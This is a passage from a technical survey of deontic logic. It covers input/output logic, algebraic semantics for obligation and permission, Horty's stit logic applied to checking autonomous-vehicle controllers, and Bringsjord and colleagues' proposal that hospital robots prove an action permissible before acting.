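It is also unclear when to apply the constraint. If a cottage with a dog needs only a warning sign, the unconstrained output is "no fence, no dog, a sign". This output is consistent in itself but not with the presence of the dog. Makinson and van der Torre suggest cutting the output if the dog is there to stay, but perhaps not if the owner could still remove the dog. The logic therefore requires specifying which facts are settled, as the rankings of worlds did.

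### Conflicts

The same construction handles conflicts that arise without any violation. The woman with two incompatible promises ought to meet Jones and ought not to meet him, which gives the norms (⊤, j) and (⊤, ¬j). Each maximal subset contains only one of them. A cautious reasoner accepts only what both outputs share, while a bolder one chooses an output. Suppose she must also visit Tom, and must hand him a letter if she visits him. Under out₃, both outputs contain both duties, so even the cautious reasoner concludes that she ought to hand over the letter. Several of the conflict-tolerant logics could not derive that conclusion.

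Caution can still remove too much. In *What is Input/Output Logic?* (2007), a later version of their overview, Makinson and van der Torre discuss a code shaped like a Möbius strip, with the norms (a, x), (x, y) and (y, ¬a). For example, if Alice is invited, Bob must be; if Bob is, Carol must be; and if Carol is, Alice must not be. Suppose Alice has been invited. With reuse, the three norms together contradict this fact, but any two are consistent with it. The three maximal subsets require, respectively, nothing, Bob's invitation, and the invitations of both Bob and Carol. No requirement is common to all three, so the cautious reasoner does not have to invite even Bob.

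### Subordination algebras

De Domenico, Farjami and colleagues (2022), in *Subordination Algebras as Semantic Environment of Input/Output Logic*, match these rules to subordination algebras, which mathematicians had studied for other reasons. A subordination algebra is a Boolean algebra with a relation ≺ between its elements. Here a ≺ x means that x is required given a.

| Clause | Input/output rule |
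|---|---|
| If a ≤ b and b ≺ x, then a ≺ x | Strengthening the input |
| If a ≺ x and x ≤ y, then a ≺ y | Weakening the output |
| If a ≺ x and a ≺ y, then a ≺ x × y | Conjoining outputs |
| If a ≺ x and b ≺ x, then a + b ≺ x | Reasoning by cases |
| 1 ≺ 1 | Tautologies are always required |
| 0 ≺ 0 | None |

The requirements for a given condition form a filter, and the conditions that trigger a given requirement form an ideal. A model of a code interprets its propositions as elements of the algebra so that a ≺ x for every norm (a, x). The outputs correspond to the smallest relation that contains the code and satisfies the clauses for the chosen operation.

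The clause 0 ≺ 0 seems harmless, since it concerns only an impossible condition. But it does not combine well with reuse, which says that if a ≺ x and a × x ≺ y, then a ≺ y. Let p be "the borrower keeps her promise":

1. 1 ≺ p. The promise is binding.
2. −p ≺ p. From 1, by strengthening the input.
3. −p × p ≺ y, for any y. From 0 ≺ 0, by weakening the output.
4. −p ≺ y. From 2 and 3, by reuse.

So if she breaks her promise, everything is required of her. The full list of clauses therefore suits out₂ better than out₃ or out₄. De Domenico and colleagues leave 0 ≺ 0 out of the clauses for all four operations and call the more general structures proto-subordination algebras.

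### Back to modal operators and worlds

In a finite subordination algebra, the ideal of conditions that require x has a largest member, ■x, and the filter of requirements given a has a smallest member, ◇a. It follows that

a ≺ x if and only if a ≤ ■x if and only if ◇a ≤ x.

The element ■x is the proposition that x is obligatory, and ■ obeys the two equations of a modal algebra. The element ◇a combines all the duties that hold given a, so ◇ does not mean "possibly" here. For example, if a code's only norm is (⊤, p), every condition requires p and 1, but only the impossible condition requires 0 or −p. So ■p = ■1 = 1 and ■0 = ■(−p) = 0, which means this single norm generates the whole two-world promise model.

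In an infinite algebra, these largest and smallest members may be missing. For example, the rich donor who must give more than n pounds, for every n, has no strongest duty that she could fulfil. De Domenico and colleagues therefore let ■ and ◇ take values in a larger algebra, and call the structure a slanted algebra. If the original algebra is Boolean, the larger one consists of all sets of its ultrafilters. In the donor's case, ◇1 is the set of ultrafilters in which her gift exceeds every whole number of pounds.

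Each further rule for norms becomes an inequality. For instance, reuse becomes ◇a ≤ ◇(a × ◇a), which means that anything that would be required once the duties given a were fulfilled is already required given a.

The ultrafilters also serve as worlds. An ultrafilter v is acceptable from u if v contains x whenever u contains some a with a ≺ x. This generalises the relation that Jónsson and Tarski used, and properties of ≺ correspond to properties of the frame:

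| Property of ≺ | Relation between worlds |
|---|---|
| If a ≺ x, then a ≤ x | Reflexive |
| If a ≺ c, then a ≺ b and b ≺ c for some b | Transitive |
| If a ≺ b and b ≺ c, then a ≺ c | Dense: if v is acceptable from w, some u is acceptable from w and has v acceptable from it |

The first row describes a code that nobody can break, because it requires only what is already the case. The last row describes norms that form chains, which correspond to the modal formula OOp → Op.

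A possible-worlds model can thus represent norms treated as pairs whenever all the clauses hold. The main exceptions are out₁ and out₃, which lack reasoning by cases. In a Kripke model, if phoning is obligatory at every world where the customer is late and at every world where she has damaged the car, it is obligatory at every world where either is true. Such a model therefore cannot represent a code that imposes the duty in each case but not when it is known only that at least one case holds.

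### Negative permission

Negative permission is a conditional form of weak permission. An action x is negatively permitted given a if (a, ¬x) is not an output. For example, the rental contract has no rule about the radio, so the customer may play it.

Unlike an obligation, a negative permission can disappear when the condition becomes stronger. Suppose a car park has the single norm (no badge, don't park). With no information about a driver, parking is negatively permitted because nothing triggers the norm. Adding the condition that she has no badge triggers the norm and removes the permission. A barrier that opened whenever parking was negatively permitted would admit every driver whose badge it had not checked.

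De Domenico, Farjami and colleagues (2024), in *Obligations and permissions, algebraically*, represent negative permission by a precontact algebra. This is a Boolean algebra with a relation C, where a C x means that x is permitted given a. It has three clauses:

- If a C x, then neither a nor x is 0.
- a C (x + y) if and only if a C x or a C y.
- (a + b) C x if and only if a C x or b C x.

The second clause is von Wright's principle of deontic distribution with an added condition. Precontact and subordination algebras carry the same information, because a C x holds exactly when a ≺ −x does not.

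### Static and dynamic permission

Many codes also state permissions explicitly, and further permissions may follow from these. Let P be a set of explicit permissions, written as pairs like the norms. Then x is statically permitted given a if (a, x) is an output of G together with one member of P. Suppose the contract permits customers over 25 to drive abroad, and requires anyone driving abroad to carry insurance papers. Under out₃, a customer over 25 is statically permitted to drive abroad with the papers, but not without them.

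The definition adds only one permission at a time because separate permissions need not combine. For example, a driver can be permitted to turn left and permitted to turn right but not to do both. Unlike strong permission in Segerberg's logic, static permission extends from an action to whatever the action entails, not to its more specific forms, so the cookie argument fails.

Dynamic permission restricts future legislation. A proposition x is dynamically permitted given a if adding the prohibition (a, ¬x) to the code would forbid something that is statically permitted under some possible condition. For example, the rental company cannot forbid all its customers to drive abroad, because by strengthening the input, this prohibition would also apply to customers over 25, whom the contract permits to do so. Driving abroad is therefore dynamically permitted given ⊤, although it is not statically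 permitted given ⊤. The contract is still compatible with forbidding customers under 25 to drive abroad, so the dynamic permission gives a 20-year-old no right to do so.

*Obligations and permissions on selfextensional logics* (De Domenico, Farjami and colleagues, 2024) proves that every static permission with a consistent condition is also dynamic, provided that a proposition and its negation together imply everything. Static permissions with consistent conditions are also negative permissions exactly when the code and the explicit permissions are "cross-coherent", meaning that no static permission contradicts an obligation under the same consistent condition. A contract that permitted customers over 25 to drive abroad but forbade everyone to do so would not be cross-coherent. The companion paper on algebras expresses cross-coherence with modal operators and adds operators for prohibition.

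### Other logics underneath

So far, the propositions in the pairs have obeyed classical logic. De Domenico and colleagues generalise the theory to selfextensional logics, in which equivalent formulas can replace each other inside any formula. These include intuitionistic logic (the constructive logic of Heyting algebras) and De Morgan logic, where a contradiction need not imply everything.

Some of these logics have no suitable negation, so the definitions cannot use it. x is now negatively permitted if it is consistent with everything the code requires under the given condition, where two propositions are inconsistent if together they imply everything. In classical and intuitionistic logic, this agrees with the old definition if the code's outputs obey the weakening rule. The definition of static permission stays the same. The definition of dynamic permission replaces the negation of x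 with propositions inconsistent with x, and treats the negation of the permitted item the same way.

The new definition gives an odd result in De Morgan logic. If the code's only norm is (⊤, p), then ¬p is negatively permitted even though p is obligatory, because p and ¬p together do not imply everything. De Morgan logic allows reasoning with contradictory information, but its notion of inconsistency is too weak for an obligation to rule out the opposite permission.

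### Computing the output

Input/output logic suits computers because most of its reasoning can be done in classical logic. To test whether x is an output under out₁, a program checks for each norm whether the facts entail its condition. It then collects the requirements of the norms that apply and checks whether they entail x. For n norms this takes n + 1 tests, each a propositional satisfiability problem. With reuse, the program adds the collected requirements to the facts and repeats the process until no new norms apply. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) takes this general approach, translating input/output reasoning into satisfiability problems that existing solvers can handle.

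Constraints make the task harder, since a code may have a very large number of maximal subsets. Checking whether constraints are needed is sometimes easy. Makinson and van der Torre found that under out₄, the output is consistent with the facts exactly when the facts are consistent with the set of all statements a → x that correspond to the norms, so one satisfiability test is enough. This test does not work for out₁. With the norms (a, x) and (x, ¬a) and the fact a, the corresponding statements contradict the fact, but out₁ yields only x and its consequences, which are consistent with a.

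## What an agent ought to bring about: stit logic and the checking of vehicles

The norm (late, phone) requires a phone call without specifying who must make it, and the O operator of SDL also leaves out the agent. If it ought to be that two cars do not collide, neither driver can tell whether she has to brake. People who read a contract infer the missing agent from context, but a program that steers one of the cars needs the agent to be in the formula.

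Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, distinguish four claims about a car: it will change lanes, it can change lanes, it sees to it that it changes lanes, and it ought to change lanes. A car that slides into another lane on ice changes lanes without seeing to it that it does. Stit logic, named after "sees to it that", has a separate operator for the third claim. Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff began developing it in the late 1980s, and Horty's 2001 book added a theory of obligation.

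### Moments, histories and choices

A stit model is a tree of moments. Each moment has one past and may have many futures, and a history is a complete path through the tree. "The car will stop" may be true on one history through a moment and false on another, so the logic evaluates formulas at a moment m together with a history h. Such a pair works like a possible world. *A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics*, by Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues, restates Horty's logic as a Kripke model in this way. One relation joins worlds that share a moment. For each agent, another relation joins worlds that share a moment and in which she makes the same choice.

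At each moment an agent has a finite number of choices. These partition the histories through that moment, so each history belongs to exactly one choice. By choosing, she narrows the future to the histories in one cell of the partition. Which of them comes about depends on chance, on other agents and on her own later choices. Two conditions apply:

- **No choice between undivided histories.** If two histories still share a later moment, they belong to the same choice now.
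- **Independence of agents.** Every choice open to one agent is compatible with every choice the others can make at the same moment.

The formula [α stit: A], "agent α sees to it that A", is true at m/h if A is true on every history in α's choice that contains h. By this definition, everyone sees to it that the sun rises, because it rises on every history. A stricter operator, [α dstit: A], also requires A to be false on some history through m, which excludes whatever was going to happen anyway.

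### The gambling case

Horty assigns each history a numerical value, which lets him test the Meinong-Chisholm reduction. The reduction defines what an agent ought to do as what it ought to be the case that she does. If it ought to be that A when A is true on all the best histories through the present moment, then by the reduction, α ought to see to it that A when [α stit: A] is true on all of those histories.

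In Horty's example, a gambler has 5. She can keep it or stake it on a bet that leaves her with either 10 or 0.

| History | Choice | Value |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | Gamble | 10 |
| h₂ | Gamble | 0 |
| h₃ | Keep the 5 | 5 |

The best history is h₁. She gambles in h₁ and in every other history in the same choice, so "she sees to it that she gambles" is true on h₁. The reduction therefore implies that she ought to gamble, whatever the odds. But she cannot choose h₁ alone, only {h₁, h₂} or {h₃}.

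Horty therefore compares choices. One choice is at least as good as another if each of its histories is at least as valuable as each history of the other, and it is better if the converse does not also hold. A choice is optimal if no other choice is better. The formula ⊙[α stit: A], read "α ought to see to it that A", is true if every optimal choice guarantees A.

Gambling yields either 0 or 10 and keeping the money yields 5, so neither choice is at least as good as the other. Both are therefore optimal, and the gambler is obliged neither to gamble nor to refrain.

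The disagreement comes from inheritance. "It ought to be that she gambles and wins" is a reasonable remark about the best outcome, and by inheritance it ought then to be that she gambles. Horty's ⊙ also obeys inheritance, but the premise is false for ⊙ because no choice guarantees that she gambles and wins. The case is a good reason to reject the reduction because it requires no unusual view about gambling, only the assumption that an agent can't be obliged to do what she can't make sure of.

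### What the others might do

When several agents act at once, Horty compares agent α's choices separately for each combination of choices the others could make. For example, if a driver can dip her headlights or leave them on full beam while an oncoming driver goes slowly or fast, he compares her two options once for each of the other driver's speeds.

| | Other driver slow | Other driver fast |
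|---|---|---|
| Dip | 6 | 4 |
| Full beam | 5 | 3 |

Dipping gives a higher value than full beam whichever speed the other driver picks, so it dominates full beam, and she ought to dip. Comparing all the histories at once would not make either choice better, because dipping's lowest value, 4, is less than full beam's highest, 5. The dominance argument depends on the independence of agents. If dipped lights caused the other driver to speed up, dipping would yield 4 and full beam 5, so full beam would be better.

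Horty's conditional ought, ⊙([α stit: A]/B), compares only the histories on which B is true. *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (Shea-Blymyer, 2021) applies it to the cottage fence. No fence has value 9, a white fence 8 and a fence of another colour 7. The owner ought to see to it that there is no fence, and if there is one, she ought to see to it that it is white. The two rules are consistent even if she chooses to build a fence.

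They are inconsistent if the fence is already there and cannot be removed. Every choice then guarantees a fence, so by definition she ought to see to it that there is one. As with the rankings of worlds, an ought evaluated now can no longer express a violation that is already settled.

### Murakami's axioms

Yuko Murakami axiomatised Horty's ought in 2004. According to Shea-Blymyer, Murakami proved that the logic without temporal and conditional operators has a finite set of axioms and is decidable, so a program can always determine whether a formula is a theorem. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) lists the principles that govern this ought in its system. Here □p means that p is settled (true on every history through the moment), and ◇p means that p is true on at least one of them.

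- **K:** ⊙[α stit: p → q] → (⊙[α stit: p] → ⊙[α stit: q]).
- **Settled facts:** □p → ([α stit: p] ∧ ⊙[α stit: p]).
- **Settled oughts:** □⊙[α stit: p] ∨ □¬⊙[α stit: p]. What an agent ought to do does not vary between histories.
- **Action:** ⊙[α stit: p] → ⊙[α stit: [α stit: p]].
- **Ought implies can:** ⊙[α stit: p] → ◇[α stit: p].
- **Independence:** if each of several agents can see to something, they can all do so at once.

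Murakami also argued that the simplified logic is essentially SDL and shares its paradoxes. Adding agency corrects the gambling case, but an obligation still extends to whatever it logically entails. Ross's paradox, for example, returns because a choice that guarantees posting the letter also guarantees posting it or burning it.

No formula in this fragment mentions values. A theorem prover using the axioms must receive some obligations as premises, as with the hospital robots in the next section.

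### Agents who lack knowledge

A doctor who ought to stop a patient's bleeding may have an excuse if she does not know how. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen distinguish what an agent ought to do given the facts (the objective ought) from what she ought to do given what she can tell (the subjective ought). They test the distinction on three of Horty's puzzles, in which someone places a coin on a table and hides it. The agent may bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. A correct bet pays 10 and a wrong one pays nothing. Only the payment for not betting differs between the puzzles.

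| Payment for not betting | Objective ought | Subjective ought |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Bet | Neither to bet nor to refrain |
| 10 | Neither to bet nor to refrain | Refrain |
| 0 | Bet and win | Bet |

The first puzzle has the same payoffs as the gambling case, but the coin has already landed. The only optimal choice is to bet on the side it shows, so the agent objectively ought to bet. She knows this, but she doesn't know which bet to make.

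The subjective ought compares an agent's choices across every situation she cannot distinguish from the actual one. Betting on heads gives 10 or 0, betting on tails gives 0 or 10, and not betting gives 5 either way. None of these choices dominates another, so the obligation to bet disappears. In the second puzzle, not betting gives 10 either way and dominates both bets.

For the third puzzle, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen list all three choices as subjectively optimal, but their own definition excludes not betting, which gives 0 in both situations and is therefore worse than either bet. Excluding it adds a subjective obligation to bet, which seems right, since betting costs nothing. Their main conclusion, that she has no subjective obligation to win, still holds because neither bet guarantees a win in both situations.

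Neither ought implies the other. The subjective one satisfies a stronger version of "ought implies can", on which an agent who subjectively ought to see to something can do it knowingly. The completeness proof uses models with two value functions, one for each ought. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen concede that this device has no philosophical grounding, and their solution to the puzzles does not depend on it.

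### Ensuring and admitting

Stit logicians usually define permission as the dual of ought, as in SDL. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (Shi 2024) shows that permissions for agents need a finer distinction, between ensuring an outcome and admitting it. An action ensures an outcome if the outcome follows whatever other agents do, and admits it if the outcome follows for at least some of the actions they might take.

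In Shi's example, a city permits a new factory on a river to dump any amount of a pollutant "as long as the fish is not killed". More than 100 grams in total kills the fish, and a second factory upstream can dump up to 60 grams a day. The new factory's limit is 40 grams if the permission covers only amounts that ensure the fish survive, and 100 grams if it covers every amount that admits their survival.

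Both of these are strong permissions, since they cover every action of the kind described. The weak versions require only that at least one action of that kind be permitted. If a contract obliges the factory to dump at least 30 grams, a permitted amount such as 35 ensures survival. If the minimum is 50, no permitted amount ensures survival, though some leave it possible. Shi proves that none of the four permissions can be defined from the others, and gives a complete set of axioms for the four together.

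The usual dual of obligation is a weak permission to allow A. It is true if some optimal choice does not rule out A, even if that choice leaves A to chance. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe the same definition as the ability to ensure A without violating an obligation, which is a stronger claim.

### Writing down rules for cars

Intel's Mobileye division proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules meant to prevent all accidents if every car follows them. Mobileye stated the mechanics of braking and distance in equations and the rules in English. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translate four of the six rules into Horty's logic, extended with a standard language for statements about time. They leave out the other two, on areas of limited visibility and on avoiding accidents where possible, as too vague to formalise.

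For "Do not hit someone from behind", they offer two translations. Let c mean that the car hits the one ahead.

- ⊙[α stit: ¬c]: the car ought to see to it that it does not hit the car ahead.
- ⊙[α stit: ¬[α dstit: c]]: the car ought to see to it that it does not deliberately bring about such a collision.

When a collision is inevitable, no choice guarantees ¬c, so the first obligation no longer holds. The second still holds, but every choice satisfies it, because an agent cannot deliberately bring about what is inevitable. The second is also much more permissive in ordinary traffic, since it rules out choices that make a collision certain but allows choices that make one very likely. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas expect a lower-level controller to handle such risks.

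The rule "Right-of-way is given, not taken" was harder to formalize. Their first version obliges each car to see to it that either it does not proceed or every other car has given way. They prove that if an agent ought to ensure "A or B", and A is impossible, the agent ought to ensure B. A car that skids into a junction cannot avoid proceeding, so it would be obliged to make all the others give way.

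To avoid this, they adopt the rule that a car that has not been granted right of way does not proceed. The change doesn't help, because "if not granted, then not proceeding" is equivalent to "granted or not proceeding", so by their own theorem the skidding car is now obliged to see to it that it is granted right of way. They also note that the rule lets traffic come to a standstill, and they add an obligation on all the cars as a group to give way to one of them.

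The rule about changing lanes shows that translating a rule into logic can determine what it requires without anyone noticing. Mobileye wanted cars not to wait indefinitely for a perfect gap. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, worded this as "you should not wait" and made it an obligation. A year later they worded it as "you do not have to wait" and made it a permission, so a cautious car that keeps waiting breaks the 2020 version but complies with the later one.

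### Accidents between other cars

The most striking result concerns a principle of RSS that each car is responsible only for accidents between itself and others. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point out that a driver who brakes repeatedly may cause the driver behind her to do the same, until a third car runs into the second. They argue as follows, with a for an accident between two other cars:

1. To facilitate the accident is to see to it deliberately: [α dstit: a].
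2. To refrain from facilitating it is [α dstit: ¬[α dstit: a]].
3. RSS allows a car to refrain from refraining.
4. In stit logic, refraining from refraining is equivalent to doing.
5. So RSS allows a car to facilitate the accident.

Step 4 is sound. If some available choices deliberately bring about a, refraining means making one of the other choices. Refraining from refraining means making a choice that rules out refraining, which must be one of those that bring about a.

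Step 1 is the weak point. The formula [α dstit: a] is true only if α's choice guarantees the accident. Repeated braking doesn't guarantee it, because the drivers behind may keep their distance, so the formula is false in the example that motivates the argument. In Shi's terms, braking only admits the accident, but almost all driving does that too. Facilitating an accident presumably means making it more likely, and the logic has no probabilities.

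Step 3 treats the absence of a duty as a permission, which is the closure principle that von Wright questioned. The criticism of RSS is still fair, because the proposal contains no duty to avoid provoking crashes between others. But this is clear from the proposal's wording, and the proof adds little.

### Duties over time

If someone ought to visit an ill relative today or tomorrow and does not go today, it seems that she ought to go tomorrow. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that the logic does not imply this, because obligations at each moment depend only on the histories that remain. They prove that some duties carry over if the agent has acted optimally. But an optimal choice guarantees whatever she ought to do, so every remaining history then includes the visit and she cannot fail to make it. For an agent who has neglected a duty, they have to assume a model in which fulfilling it is optimal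 at the next moment.

A designer can choose values with this effect. In an example from the 2020 paper, a car is behind a slower one and ought to stay in its lane. If it pulls out anyway, its best histories from then on are those where it returns within two steps, so it ought to return within two steps, and the designer doesn't have to write a separate rule for this.

### Checking what a controller ought to do

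Engineers usually describe a controller as an automaton, a finite set of states with transitions between them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas define a stit automaton, in which each transition has an action and a numerical weight. The same action in a given state may lead to several different states. The possible runs from a state form a tree, in which the actions are the choices and the runs are the histories. A function combines the weights along a run into its value, which may be their minimum, their long-run average or a sum that discounts later weights. For example, if the weights are times to collision and the function takes the minimum, a run's value is the shortest time to collision along it.

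To find out whether the controller has an obligation to see to it that A, the algorithm works in four steps:

1. For each action available in the state, build a copy of the automaton in which every run begins with that action.
2. Compute the highest and lowest value of any run in each copy.
3. Discard an action if the lowest value of some other action is above its highest value. The remaining actions count as optimal.
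4. Use an ordinary model checker to test whether A is true on every run of each remaining copy. If so, the controller has the obligation.

The method establishes what the controller ought to do, and whether it does so is a separate question.

Step 3 does not quite match Horty's definition. In the headlights example, dipping has values from 4 to 6 and full beam from 3 to 5. The ranges overlap, so the algorithm keeps both choices and finds no obligation to dip, although dipping dominates. Ties cause a similar error. If a bet of 5 returned either 5 or 0, keeping the money would dominate, but the algorithm would keep both choices because 5 is not above 5. For an agent alone in the model, only ties cause a discrepancy.

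### The highway controller

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas implemented the method in Python, using the model checker nuXmv for step 4. They tested it on a controller that Alain Girault published in 2004, which lets a car join a highway, cruise and leave. No collisions occur if every car uses the controller, but in the automaton another driver may be reckless, so almost every state can lead to a collision.

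The car therefore has an obligation to avoid collisions only in the state where it has given up trying to enter. In the other states, none of its actions guarantees that nobody will hit it. Even on the condition that no collision ever happens, it has no obligation to see to it that none happens. In Hansson's semantics, an obligation of this form, O(p/p), is trivially true. It can fail here because a choice must guarantee the required outcome on all its histories, including those where the condition is false.

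They also asked whether an ambulance is permitted to reach the exit within four steps. The checker confirmed that it is, but only in the weak sense that some optimal action leaves this possible.

They then changed the automaton so that a collision happens only if the car does not yield and the other driver is aggressive. The table gives the results at the point of entry, where "assertive" means not deliberately waiting for right of way and "aggressive" means deliberately making sure not to wait.

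| | Original | Changed, yielding weighted heavily | Changed, not yielding also optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought to avoid a collision at the next step | No | Yes | No |
| May drive assertively | Yes, trivially | No | Yes |
| May drive aggressively | No | No | Yes |

The last two columns describe the same car on the same road and differ only in the weights. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas report no run times, and the automaton is small enough to fit in one diagram. The tests show that the procedure works on an example, but not that it would work on a realistic controller. A later section describes similar checks on learned policies.

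### Where the values come from

Horty's definition derives obligations from values, but someone has to supply the values. The designers chose them in the highway tests, and a small change replaced a duty to avoid a collision with a permission to be aggressive. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest that future tools could adjust the weights automatically until the system has a given obligation. That would be useful engineering, but the weights would then only encode rules that people had already chosen, so they would give no independent reason for the obligation.

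Weights can also create duties that nobody intended. An agent ought to bring about whatever all its optimal choices guarantee, even if it had nothing to do with how the designer set the values. In the slower-car example, if every history in which the car stays in its lane happens to keep the motor's energy use below some limit, the car ought to keep it below that limit.

The 2020 paper assumes that all agents share one set of values, which suits cars that cooperate to avoid collisions but not drivers who each want to arrive first. Shea-Blymyer describes a game in which one player holds two left shoes and the other holds two right shoes. Each may give away none, one or both. If each player's own payoff is the measure, giving none dominates, so each ought to give none and gets a payoff of 2. If both had violated this obligation by giving one shoe, each would have got 3.

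### What dominance leaves open

Dominance does not depend on probability. The gambler has no obligation to gamble or to refrain, even if her chance of winning, or of losing, is one in a million. An overtaking manoeuvre that usually ends in a crash is still optimal if it might save a few seconds and waiting cannot. Under the usual definition of permission, every optimal choice is permitted, so when neither overtaking nor waiting is obligatory, the car may overtake. The rule would be cautious if the car had to stop in such cases.

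The algorithm makes abstention more common because it takes an action's lowest value over every later run, including those where the car itself makes a terrible choice. If joining the highway and waiting can both lead to such a run, their ranges of values will usually overlap, even if the car would in fact behave sensibly.

Baniasadi and colleagues mention an optimistic and a pessimistic way to extend a ranking of histories to a ranking of choices. The optimistic one compares the best outcomes of each choice, so the gambler ought to stake her money, while the pessimistic one compares the worst, so she ought to keep it. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* instead adds the agent's probabilities and makes the choice with the highest expected value optimal. The gambler then ought to bet if she thinks her chance of winning is above one half and keep her money if she thinks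 it is below. This settles most of the cases that dominance leaves open, but it requires numerical values that show how much better one outcome is than another, and probabilities for what other drivers will do.

### How the cost grows

For a single obligation, the algorithm's running time grows linearly with the size of the automaton and exponentially with the length of the formula. Rules are usually short, so the size of the automaton matters more. Modeling several cars means combining their automata, which multiplies the number of states, so five cars with ten states each give up to 100,000 combined states.

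The bound also has a separate term for the computation needed to find the best and worst runs. For the minimum, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas propose examining every simple cycle in the automaton, and the number of simple cycles can grow exponentially with the number of states. A program could avoid this by testing, for each weight, whether some endless run never falls below it.

Conditional obligations take more computation to check. The algorithm accepts only conditions that can be settled in a fixed number of steps, and it constructs a separate automaton for each initial stretch of a run that satisfies the condition. If every state has four transitions and the condition takes ten steps to settle, the algorithm may have to construct about a million automata.

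Shi's method avoids most of this work, because its models list the permitted actions in each state instead of deriving them from values. The computation it requires is proportional to the length of the formula times the size of the model. But somebody has to decide which actions are permitted for every agent in every state.

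## Proving with a machine that an action is permitted

The checks on vehicle controllers derive a car's duties from numerical values. One can also write the duties as formulas and let a theorem prover work out what they imply. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, proposed that a robot should perform an action only if there is a proof that the action is permissible "in a human-selected deontic logic". The group had presented an early version of the idea at the 2005 symposium on machine ethics.

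### A proof before every action

The prover works from three sets of formulas:

- **The ethical code.** People choose it and usually write it in English first. In a hospital, it would classify medical procedures as permitted, forbidden or obligatory in a given context.
- **General background.** This covers what any code presupposes, such as the fact that "later than" is transitive.
- **The particular setting.** An example is the floor plan of the hospital where the robot works.

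The robots must take only permissible actions and, subject to ties and conflicts, perform every relevant obligatory action. Without the second requirement, a robot could comply by never moving. If the prover reaches no verdict, the robot suspends its behaviour and consults human overseers, who can run further queries on provers and on model finders, programs that search for counterexamples.

Bringsjord and colleagues argue that proof is a better ground for trust than testing, because a robot can pass every test and still fail in the next case. They also want overseers to be able to read the proofs, so they use natural deduction, in which one makes an assumption and derives its consequences, as mathematicians do. Many automatic provers instead use resolution, whose output few people can follow.

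A robot that waits for a proof of permission needs a code that grants permissions. Whatever is obligatory is also permitted, but if the code doesn't mention window blinds, the robot can't prove that it may open one. Bringsjord and colleagues expect a realistic code to classify every basic action. Even then, the status of combined actions can remain open, as the example of driving and drinking showed.

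Writing even a short code is difficult. To illustrate this, they sketch a formula for the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, that a robot may not harm a human being or allow one to come to harm through inaction. In the formula, if x is a robot, y is a human and p is injurious to y, then x ought to see to it that ¬p. But in Horty's logic, agents ought to ensure only what they can ensure. If p is "an earthquake injures Mary", no robot can guarantee ¬p, so the formula contradicts the logic. The prover can then derive anything from the contradiction, including permission for any action. The rule would have to cover only the harms that a robot can prevent.

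### Two robots in a hospital

The worked example has two robots in an intensive care unit, each with one bad option. R₁ looks after a patient on life support and can end it without authorisation, so that the patient's organs go to five people on a waiting list (*term*). R₂ looks after a patient in severe pain, whose medication is very expensive, and can delay the painkiller to save the hospital money (*delay*).

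Two of the four available codes are harshly utilitarian and two are humane. Each kind has a narrow version that covers one robot and a full version that covers both robots.

| Code | R₁ ought to | R₂ ought to | Outcome that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow harsh | End life support | No rule | One of the two worst |
| Full harsh | End life support | Delay the painkiller | The worst |
| Narrow humane | No rule | Not delay the painkiller | The best or the second worst |
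| Full humane | Not end life support | Not delay the painkiller | The best |

Separate formulas rank the outcomes. The best is that neither robot does its bad action. Delaying the painkiller alone is bad, ending life support alone is much worse, and doing both is the worst. For the full humane code, the proof runs as follows:

1. ⊙[R₁ stit: ¬term]. From the code.
2. ⊙[R₂ stit: ¬delay]. From the code.
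3. [R₁ stit: ¬term]. From 1, by an added premise about obligations.
4. [R₂ stit: ¬delay]. From 2, by the same premise.
5. The best outcome occurs. From 3 and 4.

Bringsjord and colleagues checked whether each code implies the best outcome. Only the full humane code does, and they conclude that the best outcome can be obtained only under that code. This is slightly too strong, because under the narrow humane code R₁ could still leave the life support on without being instructed to, so the best outcome is possible but not provable. An overseer who gets "no" for the other three codes would also want to know that both harsh codes guarantee the end of life support, while the narrow humane code only leaves R₁ without instructions.

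The example shows the method used before deployment, when people are choosing between codes. It does not include a robot at the bedside proving that its next action is permitted. Such a robot would be only as good as its code. Under the full harsh code, ending life support is obligatory and therefore permitted, so the prover would certify it.

### From "ought to" to "does"

Lines 3 and 4 of the proof move from what the robots ought to do to what they do. The premise behind them is that robots meet all "stringent" obligations:

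⊙[α stit: ⊙[α stit: p]] → [α stit: p]

The premise is that if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that p, then it does see to it that p. Bringsjord and colleagues explain that a person may have an obligation to be on time for a meeting, but that an obligation to see to it that one has this obligation is more severe. The codes contain only simple obligations, so the premise does not apply to them directly.

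Murakami's axioms for Horty's logic fill the gap:

1. ⊙[α stit: p]. Assumption.
2. □⊙[α stit: p]. From 1, because what an agent ought to do does not vary between histories.
3. ⊙[α stit: ⊙[α stit: p]]. From 2, because whatever is settled is obligatory.
4. [α stit: p]. From 3, by the premise about stringent obligations.

Every obligation is therefore stringent, and the premise amounts to the claim that the robots do everything they ought to do.

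Bringsjord and colleagues compare the premise to a theorem of ordinary modal logic, that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. The two formulas have a similar shape, but the premise is not a theorem, because it can be false in Horty's models. Suppose that R₁ can either leave the life support on or end it, and that leaving it on is better. On a history where R₁ ends it, R₁ still ought to leave it on, and by lines 2 and 3 this obligation is stringent. The premise is therefore an assumption about how engineers have built the robots.

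The proof assumes that the robots will obey the code. This may be reasonable, since an engineer can make a robot's motors wait for the prover, but whether the robots will obey is a large part of what the overseers wanted to know. The assumption also prevents the robots from reasoning about their own failures. If a fault causes R₁ to end the life support, adding this fact makes the theory inconsistent under the full humane code.

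### The hospital in description logic

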